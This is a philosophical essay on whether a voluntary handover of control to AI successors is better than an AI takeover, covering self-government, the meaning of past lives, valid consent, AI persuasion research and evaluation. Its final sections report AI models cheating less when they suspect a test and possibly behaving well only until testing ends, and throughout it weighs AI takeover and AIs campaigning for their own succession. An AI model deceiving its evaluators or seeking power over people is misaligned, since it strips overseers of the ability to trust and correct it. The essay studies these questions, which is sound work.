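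Even a skilled surgeon may not operate on an unwilling patient, so skill alone does not give anyone authority. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the "expert/boss fallacy". But this does not show that anything valuable is lost when wise AIs rule without authority. Someone who values self-government only as a means can also explain why we dislike the benevolent colonial ruler. We have learned to distrust such rulers, and the feeling persists even when a philosopher stipulates that this one is sincere.

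That explanation works less well for the dean who appoints the candidate Stilz wanted. Stilz knows the result and approves of it, so she has no danger to be wary of. Most people also would not let a matchmaker choose their spouse, even one who never made a mistake. But these examples involve a few colleagues or a single life, and one voter among billions is hardly the author of anything. Stilz replies that citizens are authors jointly, because no one person's contribution could sustain a state but everyone's together can. She does not think they have to be active or well informed. She skips college-wide faculty meetings and can't name all the deans, but would still be upset if someone merged her university with another.

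The objection is therefore strongest against the claim about authorship, where the loss to each person is probably modest. It is weaker against a claim based on rights, because a right does not depend on how much its holder gets out of it. Jane and Jack may find their children's schooling a nuisance, but their neighbours still have no right to take it over.

### Did humanity ever have control to lose?

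Nobody has ever governed humanity as a whole. Chin and colleagues describe humanity as having no central authority and no explicit objectives, only "goals" that emerge as billions of people and many institutions affect one another. They cite a writer who concludes that we cannot lose control over AI because we never had it.

Stilz's theory supports part of this objection. She holds that a group has a claim to self-determination only if its members have built some kind of political cooperation, such as a state or a representative movement. Humanity as a whole has very little of that. It would be an exaggeration to say that Takeover deprives humanity of authorship over its history, because so much of that history consists of people conquering each other.

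But smaller groups do govern themselves. Takeover overthrows every government on Earth, so each self-governing people loses what Libya would have lost to France, whether or not humanity is one agent. Domination also matters in either case, because Pettit holds that it matters for its effect on individuals.

Humanity sometimes acts together. Chin and colleagues mention the United Nations' development goals and the Kyoto Protocol as examples of setting goals together. The eradication of smallpox, which Carlsmith cites as proof that human agency can improve the world, was a more successful joint effort. People can lose a capacity even if they have barely used it. A teenager has never run her own life, but a guardian who made sure she never did would take a great deal from her.

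### Why a chosen transfer might be better

In Vote, too, people stop governing themselves. If self-government is valuable, giving it away may seem as bad as having it taken.

On the authorship view, Vote may be almost as bad as Takeover. Suppose the fixed loss of 10 in Takeover consists of 1 for the decision to hand over and 9 for all the later decisions people would have made. Vote avoids only the loss of 1. Someone who values self-government as a continuing activity should therefore see a large loss in both cases and should probably vote no, though defenders of choice often write as though a vote preserved everything. People who vote yes can reply that they knew about the loss of 9 and thought what they would get was worth more. A novelist who ends a series after five books also gives up the books she might have written, but she still chooses how the series ends, which she could not do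 if her publisher locked her out and hired someone else.

If what matters is a right, the difference is much clearer. Jane and Jack may ask their neighbours to take charge of the children's education, and the neighbours then wrong nobody by doing so. Altman and Wellman similarly hold that a state may choose an undemocratic government, provided it still protects human rights, and that this does not necessarily wrong citizens who would have preferred democracy. They are writing about human governments, but their reasoning does not obviously require the new rulers to be human. In Vote, people would then be exercising the right that Takeover violates.

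Consent does not remove domination. A master has the same power over a slave who once agreed to the arrangement, and John Stuart Mill denied that a person could be free to sell himself into slavery. If the people in Vote transfer control irrevocably, their successors can interfere with them at will, just as the successors in Takeover can. Pettit's objection to being ruled by kind AIs therefore counts against both cases. People could avoid domination by keeping some power to contest what the successors do and to take control back, but then they would have delegated control rather than handed it over. Domination would also end if the successors replaced humanity, because after the last generation nobody would be left to dominate.

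## Whether a chosen ending preserves the meaning of earlier human lives

Domination and lost authorship affect people alive during or after an AI takeover, but the way humanity ends might also matter for people who died long before. A doctor who spent her life working on a vaccine that nobody ever finished has in one sense worked for nothing, even if she never finds out. If this can happen to whole generations, perhaps a handover that people choose would preserve the meaning of earlier lives in a way that a takeover would not.

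### Why we need people to come after us

In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) argues that much of what we value now depends on other people living after us. Scheffler, who doesn't believe in life after death, uses "afterlife" to mean only that others go on living after we die.

Scheffler asks us to suppose that we will live a normal lifespan but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after we die. He thinks few of us would be indifferent just because we won't be there to see it, so we must care about more than our own experiences. Few of us would decide whether to welcome the asteroid by weighing the joy it would end against the misery. We would be dismayed, partly because there is, in Scheffler's words, "something approaching a conceptual connection" between valuing a thing and wanting it to last. For example, someone who says she loves her choir but doesn't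 mind whether it survives probably doesn't love it much.

Many activities would also come to seem pointless. A cancer researcher knows that a cure may be decades away, and any cure she found before the asteroid struck would help people only briefly. Today she works happily even though she may die long before anyone finds a cure, so the prospect of everyone else's death would undermine her work in a way that the prospect of her own does not.

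The asteroid would also kill the people we love, which might explain most of our dismay. Scheffler therefore turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than twenty-five years but everyone alive can live out a natural lifespan. This resembles the replacement version of Takeover, except that there are no AIs. James imagines widespread apathy, in which people lavish attention on dolls and pets, and the government opens porn shops to keep up interest in sex. Scheffler himself assumes only that people would lose confidence in the value of many things they do, and he doubts that this would be easier for those who grew up knowing they were the last generation. If he is right about that, the youngest people in Vote would have the same difficulty.

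Samuel Scheffler argues that we are less selfish than we might think, because in some respects the existence of future strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Everyone now alive will die fairly soon, and world leaders don't treat this as a crisis, but universal infertility would seem a catastrophe.

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the scenario in James's novel is catastrophic because the present generation will die *and* nobody will follow it. We therefore cannot use the example to determine which loss is worse, and Hiller thinks philosophers should turn to social science to find out. This is a good objection to the ranking, but a weaker one to the more modest claim that we need some people to come after us. Scheffler allows that some things would keep their importance in an infertile world, including relief from severe pain and probably friendship.

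Our dismay at the asteroid or the infertility could be a reaction to having an ending forced on us, since nobody chooses either. But if everyone voted to stop having children, with no successors to follow, research into childhood leukaemia would soon be just as pointless as in the novel. The researcher might be calmer about it because she had agreed, but there would still be no children to treat.

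### What AI successors could carry on

Scheffler considers nonhuman successors in a note. He asks whether we need the survival of human beings, of persons of any species, or only of someone who shares our values and continues our ways of life. If shared values were all that mattered, nonhuman persons might do just as well, and human beings without our values would be no help. But he thinks the survival of humans matters to us beyond the survival of our values, since we want there to be humans even though we expect their values to change in ways we would dislike. He allows that if humans disappeared and a new species of person suddenly emerged, this might be some consolation, depending on what they were like and how their history was related to ours, but he doubts it would seem just as good.

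AI successors would be our cultural descendants, so they would have a closer connection to us than a species that appeared from nowhere. They could continue much of our science. A mathematician who leaves a conjecture behind wants someone to settle it, and an AI's proof settles it as well as a human's. Successors could therefore take care of humanity's unfinished business, at least where that business is to find something out. *Unfinished Business* traces the concern with such business to the philosopher Jonathan Bennett.

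Other research is meant to help people. A cancer researcher looks for a cure so that people will stop dying of cancer. If AI successors replaced us and then found the cure, they would have answered her question, but there would be no human patients left to treat.

AIs could also remember us, probably in more detail than our great-grandchildren would. Scheffler thinks we care about being remembered because it gives us a personal relation to the future. If people who knew and cared about us live on, their world seems to us more like "a party one had to leave early" than a gathering of strangers. A digital mind that had grown up with a man and missed him might give him this relation to the future, but an archive of all his emails would not. The successors would therefore have to be able to miss people, and the last humans would have to know them well, which is easier to imagine in Vote than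 in Takeover.

AI successors could continue some human traditions but not others. Scheffler describes traditions as practices that people devise to preserve what they value beyond a single lifetime or generation, with each generation acting as custodian for the next. AIs could become the custodians of a body of law or a style of composing. But when a grandmother teaches a child to fold dumplings, the tradition depends on hands, appetites, and affection between old and young. AIs might re-enact it perfectly, as staff at a historical village churn butter for visitors, without continuing it as family life.

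Human forms of love depend on our beginning life as helpless infants, growing old, and knowing that we will lose each other. Digital minds might love as deeply as we do, but unless their lives were very like ours, they would love differently, and human forms of love would end. This loss would occur only if they replaced us, since people could still marry, quarrel and bring up children after a transfer of control.

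Telling people that their work will continue does not preserve its meaning unless the work does continue. Scheffler imagines a drug that would make people in the infertile world believe, falsely, that humanity had a future. Their activities would matter to them again, but he expects us to say that they were mistaken. Similarly, if AIs promised to look after human science and music but dropped both when the last human died, the promise would only have comforted people.

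### Does it matter if humanity will end anyway?

Humanity cannot last forever, whatever we do about AI. Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the stars will eventually go out and leave too little energy for life, so we can only delay extinction.

In Handfield's account of "On Becoming Extinct" (2002), the philosopher James Lenman compares our dismay at imminent extinction with that of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they can't. A last generation's projects would be cut short because nobody would be there to continue them. But some generation has to be last, so Lenman says that, from an impersonal point of view, it makes "no very obvious difference" when this misfortune happens. In *Human Extinction and the Value of Our Efforts* (2004), Trisel finds this argument convincing.

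Lenman thinks each generation has good reasons of its own to want extinction to come later, though other considerations can outweigh them. Handfield argues that these reasons always favour delay. If humanity continues for another generation, the people who would have been last are better off. The new last generation suffers the misfortune of being last instead, but the delay has not made them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.

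Valuable successors complicate Handfield's argument, because much of the harm he wants to spare the last generation is the premature end of its projects. If AIs continue those projects, the last humans have less reason to mind being last. How much less depends on the projects. A couple who wanted grandchildren, for example, would gain very little.

Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, gives a different reason to postpone the end. If humanity has final value, as he believes, the appropriate response is to sustain it for as long as it can go on. This reason applies even if humanity can't last forever, just as someone who loves an old dog wouldn't have it put down merely because it will die eventually. If Frick is right, Lenman's point about timing does not excuse ending humanity early.

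Frick does not think that keeping the species alive is enough. He imagines humans continuing as separate generations, each unaware that the previous one existed and having to start from scratch. The species survives, he says, but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Finneron-Burns suggests that these people lack knowledge of and connection to those who came before and will come after. AI successors who knew our history would have some of what these people lack, although they would not have human bodies or families.

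Humanity's eventual end also raises a difficulty for Scheffler. If our activities depend on later generations for their value, the last generation's activities would lack it, and the loss might spread backwards until nothing anyone did was worthwhile. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, a review of the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures, the philosopher Mark Johnston compares this to a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with money from later ones and collapses when no more arrive.

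Scheffler thinks we need humanity to survive for a "healthy and indefinitely long period" after us, but not forever. He recalls the boy in Woody Allen's *Annie Hall* who refuses to do his homework because the universe is expanding and will one day break apart. We laugh because that day is billions of years off, but if it were due just after the boy's death, he might have a point. Scheffler isn't sure we have a reason for drawing a line between the two cases, and suspects that we don't know how to think about billions of years. Handfield also assumes that a project needs to go on for a substantial but finite time. If philosophers gave up philosophy next year, it would be a much greater blow to a living philosopher than to Plato.

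If this is right, it matters a great deal when humanity ends. An AI that replaced us next year could not justify doing so by saying that humans would die out anyway once the stars burned out. It could not use that argument consistently either, because its own civilisation would face the same end, which would make it just as unimportant how long AIs last.

### Retiring and being deposed

Now suppose that humanity's end really were close. Would it matter much whether AIs pushed us aside shortly before it?

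Imagine two headteachers who have each spent thirty years building up a school and plan to retire in June. One names her deputy as her successor, hands over the keys and leaves. The other would have done the same, but in May her deputy forges her resignation letter and changes the locks. The two deputies then run their schools equally well.

Most people would think the deputy had seriously wronged the deposed headteacher, even though she lost only a month of work. The lost time alone would be a trivial complaint. Similarly, a thief who robs a woman the day before she gives her savings to charity can't excuse the theft by saying she was about to give the money away. Being about to give something up does not entitle anyone else to take it, so the certainty of an end does little to weaken the complaint against supersession.

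One could even argue that how someone leaves matters more near the end. In her last month the headteacher would have thanked her colleagues, told her successor which pupils needed watching and decided when she was done. She can't reschedule these things as she could a cancelled holiday.

If a deputy ousts a head teacher after thirty years, the coup doesn't ruin the work she did. The children she taught to read can still read, and the deputy keeps up the science lessons she fought for. He would have done far more damage to her life's work by turning the school into a casino, even if she had freely named him as her successor.

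Scheffler writes that when we value things we "lay claim to the future", because we take it upon ourselves to judge how it should go. Someone who names an heir exercises that claim and a usurper defeats it, which might seem to give choice a larger role. But Scheffler thinks we care about wills largely because they let us help to sustain the people and things that matter to us after we die. If the usurper sustains them just as well, most of the reason for having a will is gone. Only the right to make the decision remains, and that is a better explanation of why the usurper wrongs her than of how he could make her life's work less meaningful.

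But humanity, unlike the headteachers, is not close to retirement age. An AI takeover this century would be more like deposing a headteacher in her first week than in her last month.

### Choosing heirs when the ending is not a choice

People might also have to choose a successor when they would much rather survive themselves. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, consider a slow catastrophe that humanity can no longer escape, such as runaway climate change or a series of incurable viruses. They think human beings have value that we should try to preserve, and propose building humanoid robots to inherit the Earth.

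Some of these robots would be copies of particular people. Each would learn a person's memories from stories, images, sounds and smells, and the person's character by studying how he or she had lived. Other robots would start from average human psychology. All of them would tend to be rational and to avoid harming others. The model for these robots is Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose owners want her to study their sick daughter and take the girl's place if she dies.

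Lavazza and Vilaça think such robots would probably not be conscious as we are, and concede that the robots would preserve only part of what is valuable about a human world. But they think preserving part is better than preserving nothing, and add that the robots might one day restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution towards beings like us.

Somebody would have to decide which people to copy and which traits to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça consider this almost impossible to settle by majority vote, and would instead use a machine-learning system that searches for the traits most likely to let the successors flourish. People could vote on whether to rely on the system, but they would not choose their successors directly.

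A published reply, *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, raises the concern that the proposal gives up too early, since the same effort might go into preventing extinction. It accepts that preparing for the worst can be responsible, as buying insurance is, but its main doubt is whether unconscious successors would be worth much. It raises the question of how many of us would want extra years of life as a sleepwalker, even one who wrote great books, if no one would ever consciously read them. It suggests that a planet of unconscious machines that kept making discoveries might be worth just as little. The reply concludes that the case would be much stronger for conscious successors, and that humanity's extinction might even be "benign" if individual people could survive by turning into such beings.

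The sleepwalker example is persuasive about art, friendship and fun, which seem to need somebody who enjoys them. It may be less persuasive about knowledge, since some people would still prefer a universe in which someone had worked out the laws of physics, although it is hard to see whom that would be good for.

Consenting to an ending is different from choosing an heir. Suppose humans never agreed to die out, but their AI heirs were conscious and cared about what humans care about. The last humans would still have some reason to go on composing, teaching and keeping records. So earlier lives can keep some of their meaning even when the ending is against everyone's will.

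Lavazza and Vilaça suggest that even a rogue superintelligence that replaced all humans might count as a "super-successor", because it would incorporate much of what humans had been and done. They compare it to Cain, who murdered his brother but still had both good and bad descendants. According to the reply, an AI built purely as a tool is unlikely to have the qualities they want in a successor. That is a reason to doubt that such an AI would continue our concerns, and it would apply equally if people had voted for the AI to succeed them.

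### Consent and the continuity of concerns

Consent is not enough to preserve the meaning of earlier human lives, which depends mostly on whether the successors go on caring about what people cared about. Suppose that people vote freely, with full understanding, to hand over to digital minds who will live in bliss, have no interest in anything humans ever did, and wipe the libraries to make room. In a second world, AIs take over by force, but they finish our physics, perform our music, tend our graves and tell each other our jokes. A composer who wanted her work to last would have more reason to keep writing in the second world.

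The living can't consent on behalf of the dead. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that even a unanimous decision to end humanity would be wrong, because it would wrong our forebears who sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity by making their sacrifices less worthwhile. Someone who thinks we can't wrong the dead will reject this argument, and even those who accept it may doubt how much we owe the dead. A farmer's daughter, for example, can be grateful for what her parents gave up to keep the farm and still be entitled to sell it.

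If the dead have a claim, successors can satisfy part of it. A sailor who drowned while charting a coast was working for later travellers, and digital minds could use his charts. But a mother who went hungry so that her family would survive does not get what she wanted if there are no more children, even if people voted for the handover and the successors are excellent.

AIs that continue the concerns of the last human generation may not continue those of earlier ones. In Persuasion, the AIs could talk people out of caring about family, religion or the countryside, and then faithfully continue whatever concerns were left. Human generations also drop their parents' concerns, and Scheffler accepts that they will. But they usually do so by arguing among themselves over many years, without anyone who stands to inherit directing the argument.

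Choice does make a direct difference to one kind of earlier life. Many people went to prison, and some died, so that their descendants would not have to live under rulers they had never accepted. Takeover defeats that purpose, even if the AIs commemorate those people well. In Vote, their descendants use the power they won, but use it to give that power up, and a suffragette might have mixed feelings about that. Self-government is one of the concerns that successors could continue or end, and a takeover ends it by definition. A botanist's catalogue of alpine flowers or a father's lullaby has no such connection with how power changes hands. The catalogue keeps its point if anyone afterwards still wants to know about the flowers, and the lullaby does if anyone still has a child to sing to.

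## What makes consent to a handover valid

A vote to give up self-government authorizes the handover only if the voters' consent is valid. The usual conditions for valid consent come from medicine and law, where they apply to one person at a time.

Suppose Edith, who is eighty, signs a document giving her nephew permanent control of her house, savings and medical care. Her consent is valid only if she is competent, knows what she is agreeing to, and was not threatened, tricked or manipulated into signing. Many philosophers would add that she needs an acceptable alternative to signing.

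Edith is competent if she can understand the document, weigh how it would affect her life, and reach a decision. The decision doesn't have to be wise; a competent patient may refuse a blood transfusion for reasons her doctors think absurd. Competence is a minimum standard, so having a nephew who is a brilliant accountant doesn't make Edith incompetent. For the same reason, humans would not become incompetent merely because AIs could think far better than they do.

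Harder decisions require more understanding. A six-year-old can choose a jumper but not a spouse, and perhaps no adult understands enough to choose who governs the next million years. In that case nobody could validly agree to a handover. People might still validly refuse one, because a refusal lets them reconsider when they know more and so requires less understanding. AIs could help by explaining the choice, as an interpreter helps a patient who doesn't speak the doctor's language, but people would then have to trust explanations from the AIs that would take over if they agreed.

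### Threats, offers and acceptable alternatives

A threat is a proposal to make someone worse off if she refuses, and an offer is a proposal to make her better off if she agrees. To tell them apart, we need a baseline for "worse" and "better". In his 1969 essay "Coercion", the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a master who beats his slave every morning and one day says he will skip the next day's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with what ought to happen, since the master should not beat the slave at all. Nozick thought we should use whichever baseline the person facing the proposal would prefer. The slave would prefer not to be beaten, so the proposal is a threat.

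If AIs promised to cure dementia in return for control of every government, they would be making an offer, as long as nobody was already entitled to the cure. If they already ran the hospitals and said they would stop running them unless people also handed over the governments, they would be making a threat, even if they said it politely.

Even if nobody threatens Edith, she may have no alternative. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that people are autonomous only if they have an adequate range of options, and he gave two examples of people who don't. A man trapped in a pit has enough food to live, but all his choices are trivial, such as when to eat and whether to scratch his ear. A woman on a desert island has to spend every moment escaping a fierce animal, so every choice she makes is a matter of life and death.

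Nozick thought that a choice could be voluntary even if other people's actions left only one tolerable option, as long as those people acted within their rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined twenty-six men and twenty-six women who pair off until the last two must marry each other or stay single. He considered the last marriage voluntary too, because everyone else was entitled to marry as they did.

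Olsaretti (2004), in *Liberty, Desert and the Market*, argues that having options is not enough to make a choice voluntary. On her definition, a choice is non-voluntary if someone makes it *because* there is no acceptable alternative. Acceptability is judged by an objective standard. Otherwise, a guest who could not bear any drink but champagne would be drinking it non-voluntarily. A man who hands over his wallet at gunpoint and a worker who takes a terrible job to avoid starving both choose non-voluntarily, although only the man faces a threat. The economist de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that on this account people can be forced without anyone forcing them.

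His objection matters less for whether a choice is voluntary than for what the choice permits. A woman with cancer may agree to surgery only because she will die without it. Her choice is non-voluntary by Olsaretti's definition, yet her consent is valid and the surgeon may operate. But if the surgeon had secretly given her the disease in order to operate, her consent would not excuse him. So a lack of acceptable alternatives does not always invalidate consent, but it generally does when the person who benefits from the consent wrongfully removed the alternatives.

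### Sutton's argument that succession is inevitable

If AI succession is going to happen whatever people want, they have no acceptable alternative, because they have no alternative at all. Richard Sutton gave Patel a four-part argument for this:

- Premise 1: No government or organisation gives humanity a unified view of how to run the world.
- Premise 2: Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
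- Premise 3: They will not stop at human-level intelligence, and will reach superintelligence.
- Premise 4: Over time, the most intelligent beings around will inevitably gain resources and power.
- Conclusion: Power will pass to AIs, or to humans whom AI has augmented.

Sutton made the same four points in a speech that September, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

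Premises 2 and 3 are plausible given how fast AI has progressed. Premise 1 is true today, but the argument holds only if the lack of agreement lasts and prevents people from stopping succession in particular. Countries have sometimes acted together without sharing a view of how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Superintelligence would be much harder to give up, because it would be worth far more than those chemicals and has no obvious substitute.

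Premise 4 is the most doubtful. Chess programs have beaten every human for years but own nothing, and physicists usually work for politicians. Sutton could answer that chess programs don't want anything, and that he is talking about the long run, in which humans did come to dominate less intelligent animals. This is a serious reply, but it assumes that the AIs will pursue power for themselves, or at least that nobody will keep them from getting it, and whether that is true depends partly on what people build.

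The conclusion also leaves open who would succeed us and when. Augmented humans might govern instead of AIs. Even if AIs must succeed us eventually, it doesn't follow that this must happen this century or that the successors must be a particular company's AIs.

Even if Sutton is right that succession is inevitable, people could still welcome it, and Olsaretti's examples of two city dwellers help to explain whether their acceptance would be voluntary. Daisy wants to leave her city and nobody is stopping her, but she stays non-voluntarily because she would not survive the journey across the surrounding desert. Wendy could not get past the electric fence around her city, but she stays voluntarily because she is happy there and has no wish to leave.

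Some people might resign themselves to an inevitable succession, and others might have wanted it anyway, but neither attitude amounts to consent. People can give permission only if they are able to withhold it. Someone who is content to live inside a fence has not given permission to be fenced in if the fence would have stayed up whatever she said. Even if everyone on Earth were glad of an unavoidable succession, they would have accepted it as people accept growing old, without consenting to it.

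### The argument that someone else will build it

People who build AI can argue, more modestly, that if they stop, a rival will build the successors instead and will probably build worse ones. This argument doesn't require them to think that succession is inevitable.

This reasoning can be sound for each builder but lead to a bad result for all of them together. Suppose two companies each decide whether to build successors or wait. The illustrative numbers give the value of each result to company A, then to company B.

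| | B waits | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B waits, A gets 4 by building and 3 by waiting. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by waiting. A does better by building in either case, and so does B. So both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by waiting. Waiting together is an excellent alternative to building, but neither has an acceptable alternative when it acts alone.

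If building alone is worth only 2, perhaps because even the winner would be in danger from its own AI, each company would prefer to wait as long as it could be sure the other was waiting too. Inspections might then be enough to stop the race. If building alone is worth 4, an agreement also needs penalties for cheating. In either case, "someone else will build it" is a reason for a company not to stop alone, but not a reason to refuse to stop together. A company that uses this argument while opposing any agreement makes it more likely that someone else will build it.

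An AI company might ask the public to vote to accept its successors because a rival's worse ones will arrive within the year. Voters would then be in a position like that of Raz's hunted woman, because people who have to choose quickly to survive can't consider whether they want successors at all. They may be right to vote yes, but they would only be choosing which successors to have, so their vote wouldn't be consent to having successors.

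The case of the cancer patient suggests that such a vote could be valid consent if the company asking for it had nothing to do with the danger. For example, people could validly hand control to better AIs if that were the only way to stop murderous ones that a reckless state was about to release. Nozick might even say that companies racing within their legal rights do not make anybody's choice less voluntary, just as the other couples did not force the last two to marry. But the couples were deciding about their own lives, and it is much less clear that companies have a right, without asking, to create beings that may govern everyone.

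### When a better arguer bypasses people's choice

The AIs in Persuasion threaten nobody, and people can refuse the handover, but they might still agree to it for reasons that have little to do with whether it is a good idea. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. By this definition, a speaker can be far more capable than the audience and still respect its choice. A mathematician who proves a theorem to a class has not manipulated the students, because they can check each step. It is less clear whether an argument counts as persuasion or manipulation when its steps come too fast to check.

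AI persuaders may already have this effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. The table gives the change in points, compared with people who had chatted to an AI about something neutral.

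| Human persuaders | Change they produced | How much further AI moved people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had chosen the topics, researched them for about eight paid hours, and could win cash prizes of up to £1,000. Some later spent eight more hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but they remained 4.1 points behind. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had previously raised money for the charity.

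The AI seems to have won mainly by writing more and faster. It wrote 294 words per message in less than a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human lengths and speeds, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far people's views moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had made things up.

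These findings are troubling for Persuasion because they suggest that AIs could win agreement to a bad handover about as easily as to a good one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by having AIs argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The AIs could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. But instructing them to give only accurate information made them much worse at promoting conspiracies, and later corrections reversed the increase in belief.

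Warning people that an AI will try to persuade them may not protect them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an experiment on talking people out of conspiracy beliefs, the AI was about as effective when participants received this warning. It was much less effective when it could not use evidence or reasoned counterarguments. This is partly reassuring, because it means people were responding to reasons of some sort, but they may examine those reasons less carefully when they come from an AI. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which everyone talked to an AI but some participants believed it was a person. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, because they saw little point in trying to change its mind, so it persuaded them more.

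One way to test whether a campaign respects people's choice is to ask whether the same speaker could have won them over to the opposite side. If the AIs in Persuasion could just as easily have talked everyone into refusing, the result depends on the AIs' goals. We accept jury verdicts even though a good barrister can argue either side, because another barrister answers, the judge keeps out some misleading evidence, and the jury can take its time. A campaign for succession would need similar protections. Equally able AIs could argue against the handover, all the AIs could argue slowly enough for people to check their claims, and the vote could be held long after the campaign.

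A delay between the campaign and the decision would probably help a lot. Most of the people Hackenburg and colleagues contacted again had talked to the AI about ten months earlier. Its effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable. If people still favour a handover several years after anyone last campaigned for it, the AIs' fluency is less likely to explain their agreement.

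Covert influence may be a smaller danger than open argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. People can avoid such conversations in ordinary life, which may help explain why Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence that AI's success at persuasion in studies carries over to the real world.

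That makes it less likely that today's chatbots could get people to agree without their noticing, though eight weeks is short compared with a lifetime of daily use. It does not make Persuasion much less likely, because the AIs in that case campaign openly and people listen.

When AIs campaign for their own succession, their interest in the result should count against them, and they should have to show that people understood what they agreed to. English courts are similarly suspicious of a will if the person who drafted it inherits under it. They require evidence that the testator knew and approved of the contents, even though the drafter may have been honest.

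### Preferences shaped by dependence

Edith may want her nephew in charge only because he has paid her bills for fifteen years and she no longer knows how. Nobody has deceived her, and her preference is sensible, since she would probably mismanage the accounts. But it comes as much from losing an ability as from anything good about her nephew.

The philosopher Jon Elster calls preferences that adjust to what is available "adaptive". His example is the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. People who had relied on AIs to draft laws, settle disputes and run schools might come to want AI successors in the same way. Such preferences aren't always suspect. A man who gives up his dream of being a tenor and learns to enjoy the choir has adapted well. We also want people to change their minds about AIs if the AIs turn out to be kind and competent, because that is learning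 from experience.

People may prefer government by AIs because they have learned that AIs govern well or because they have forgotten how to govern themselves, and it is hard to tell which. It would help to ask people who can still govern without AIs whether they would prefer to let AIs do it. A society considering a handover could keep some towns, courts and ministries in human hands and compare the results. If people with experience of both preferred the AIs, their preference would be much better evidence than that of people who had known only AI government. Dependence also removes alternatives. If nobody remembers how to run the power grid, refusing the successors could mean losing electricity, and people may then agree for the same reason that Daisy stays in her desert city, which is that she could not survive outside it.

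### What people would need to know about the successors

In the four cases, the successors are good by assumption, but the people deciding do not know that. They need evidence about what the AIs want and, if the AIs will replace them, about whether the AIs feel anything.

Bentham's Bulldog lists six things to look for before handing over most critical decisions:

- Alignment: strong evidence that the AIs are not secretly scheming, either because they behave well in important situations where they could misbehave, or because researchers have examined their inner workings.
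- Philosophical aptitude: a real interest in moral truth, and a willingness to hold views that people don't hold. Surveys of professional philosophers could help to measure this.
- No lock-in: a willingness to let their values change in response to new evidence.
- Coherence: fairly stable preferences that change only for good reasons, which the author thinks current AIs lack.
- Intelligence: immense superiority to humans before they take over most decisions.
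- Testing: a record of good low-stakes decisions, such as running a company, followed by a period in which humans make high-stakes decisions mostly in consultation with AIs.

This is a good list of what voters should want to know about character and ability, but it leaves out consciousness. Asking an AI if it is conscious would not settle the matter, because an AI that has learned from human writing could describe grief or joy fluently whether or not it felt either. Like Faggella's criteria for a worthy successor, the list also leaves out whether anyone agrees to the handover.

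Alignment is especially hard to establish because an AI may behave differently if it thinks someone is testing it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it was easy to cheat. It cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line reduced the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. The researcher did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

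Anthropic has found signs of the same problem by examining what happens inside a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticises the company for giving little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell how far to discount the model's good results.

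Tests can also make AIs look worse than they are. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a false explanation moved the results in the opposite direction from a true one. This may also explain why Fable 5.2 cheated less, since the added line partly revealed the test's purpose.

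Good test results are evidence about an AI, but at present they are weaker evidence than they look. Tests also can't fully reproduce the moment after a handover, when humans can no longer take power back. An AI that behaves well in every trial might be good, or it might be deliberately behaving well only until testing ends. Inspecting its inner workings could help to distinguish these cases, but would have to become much more reliable before billions of people could reasonably depend on it.

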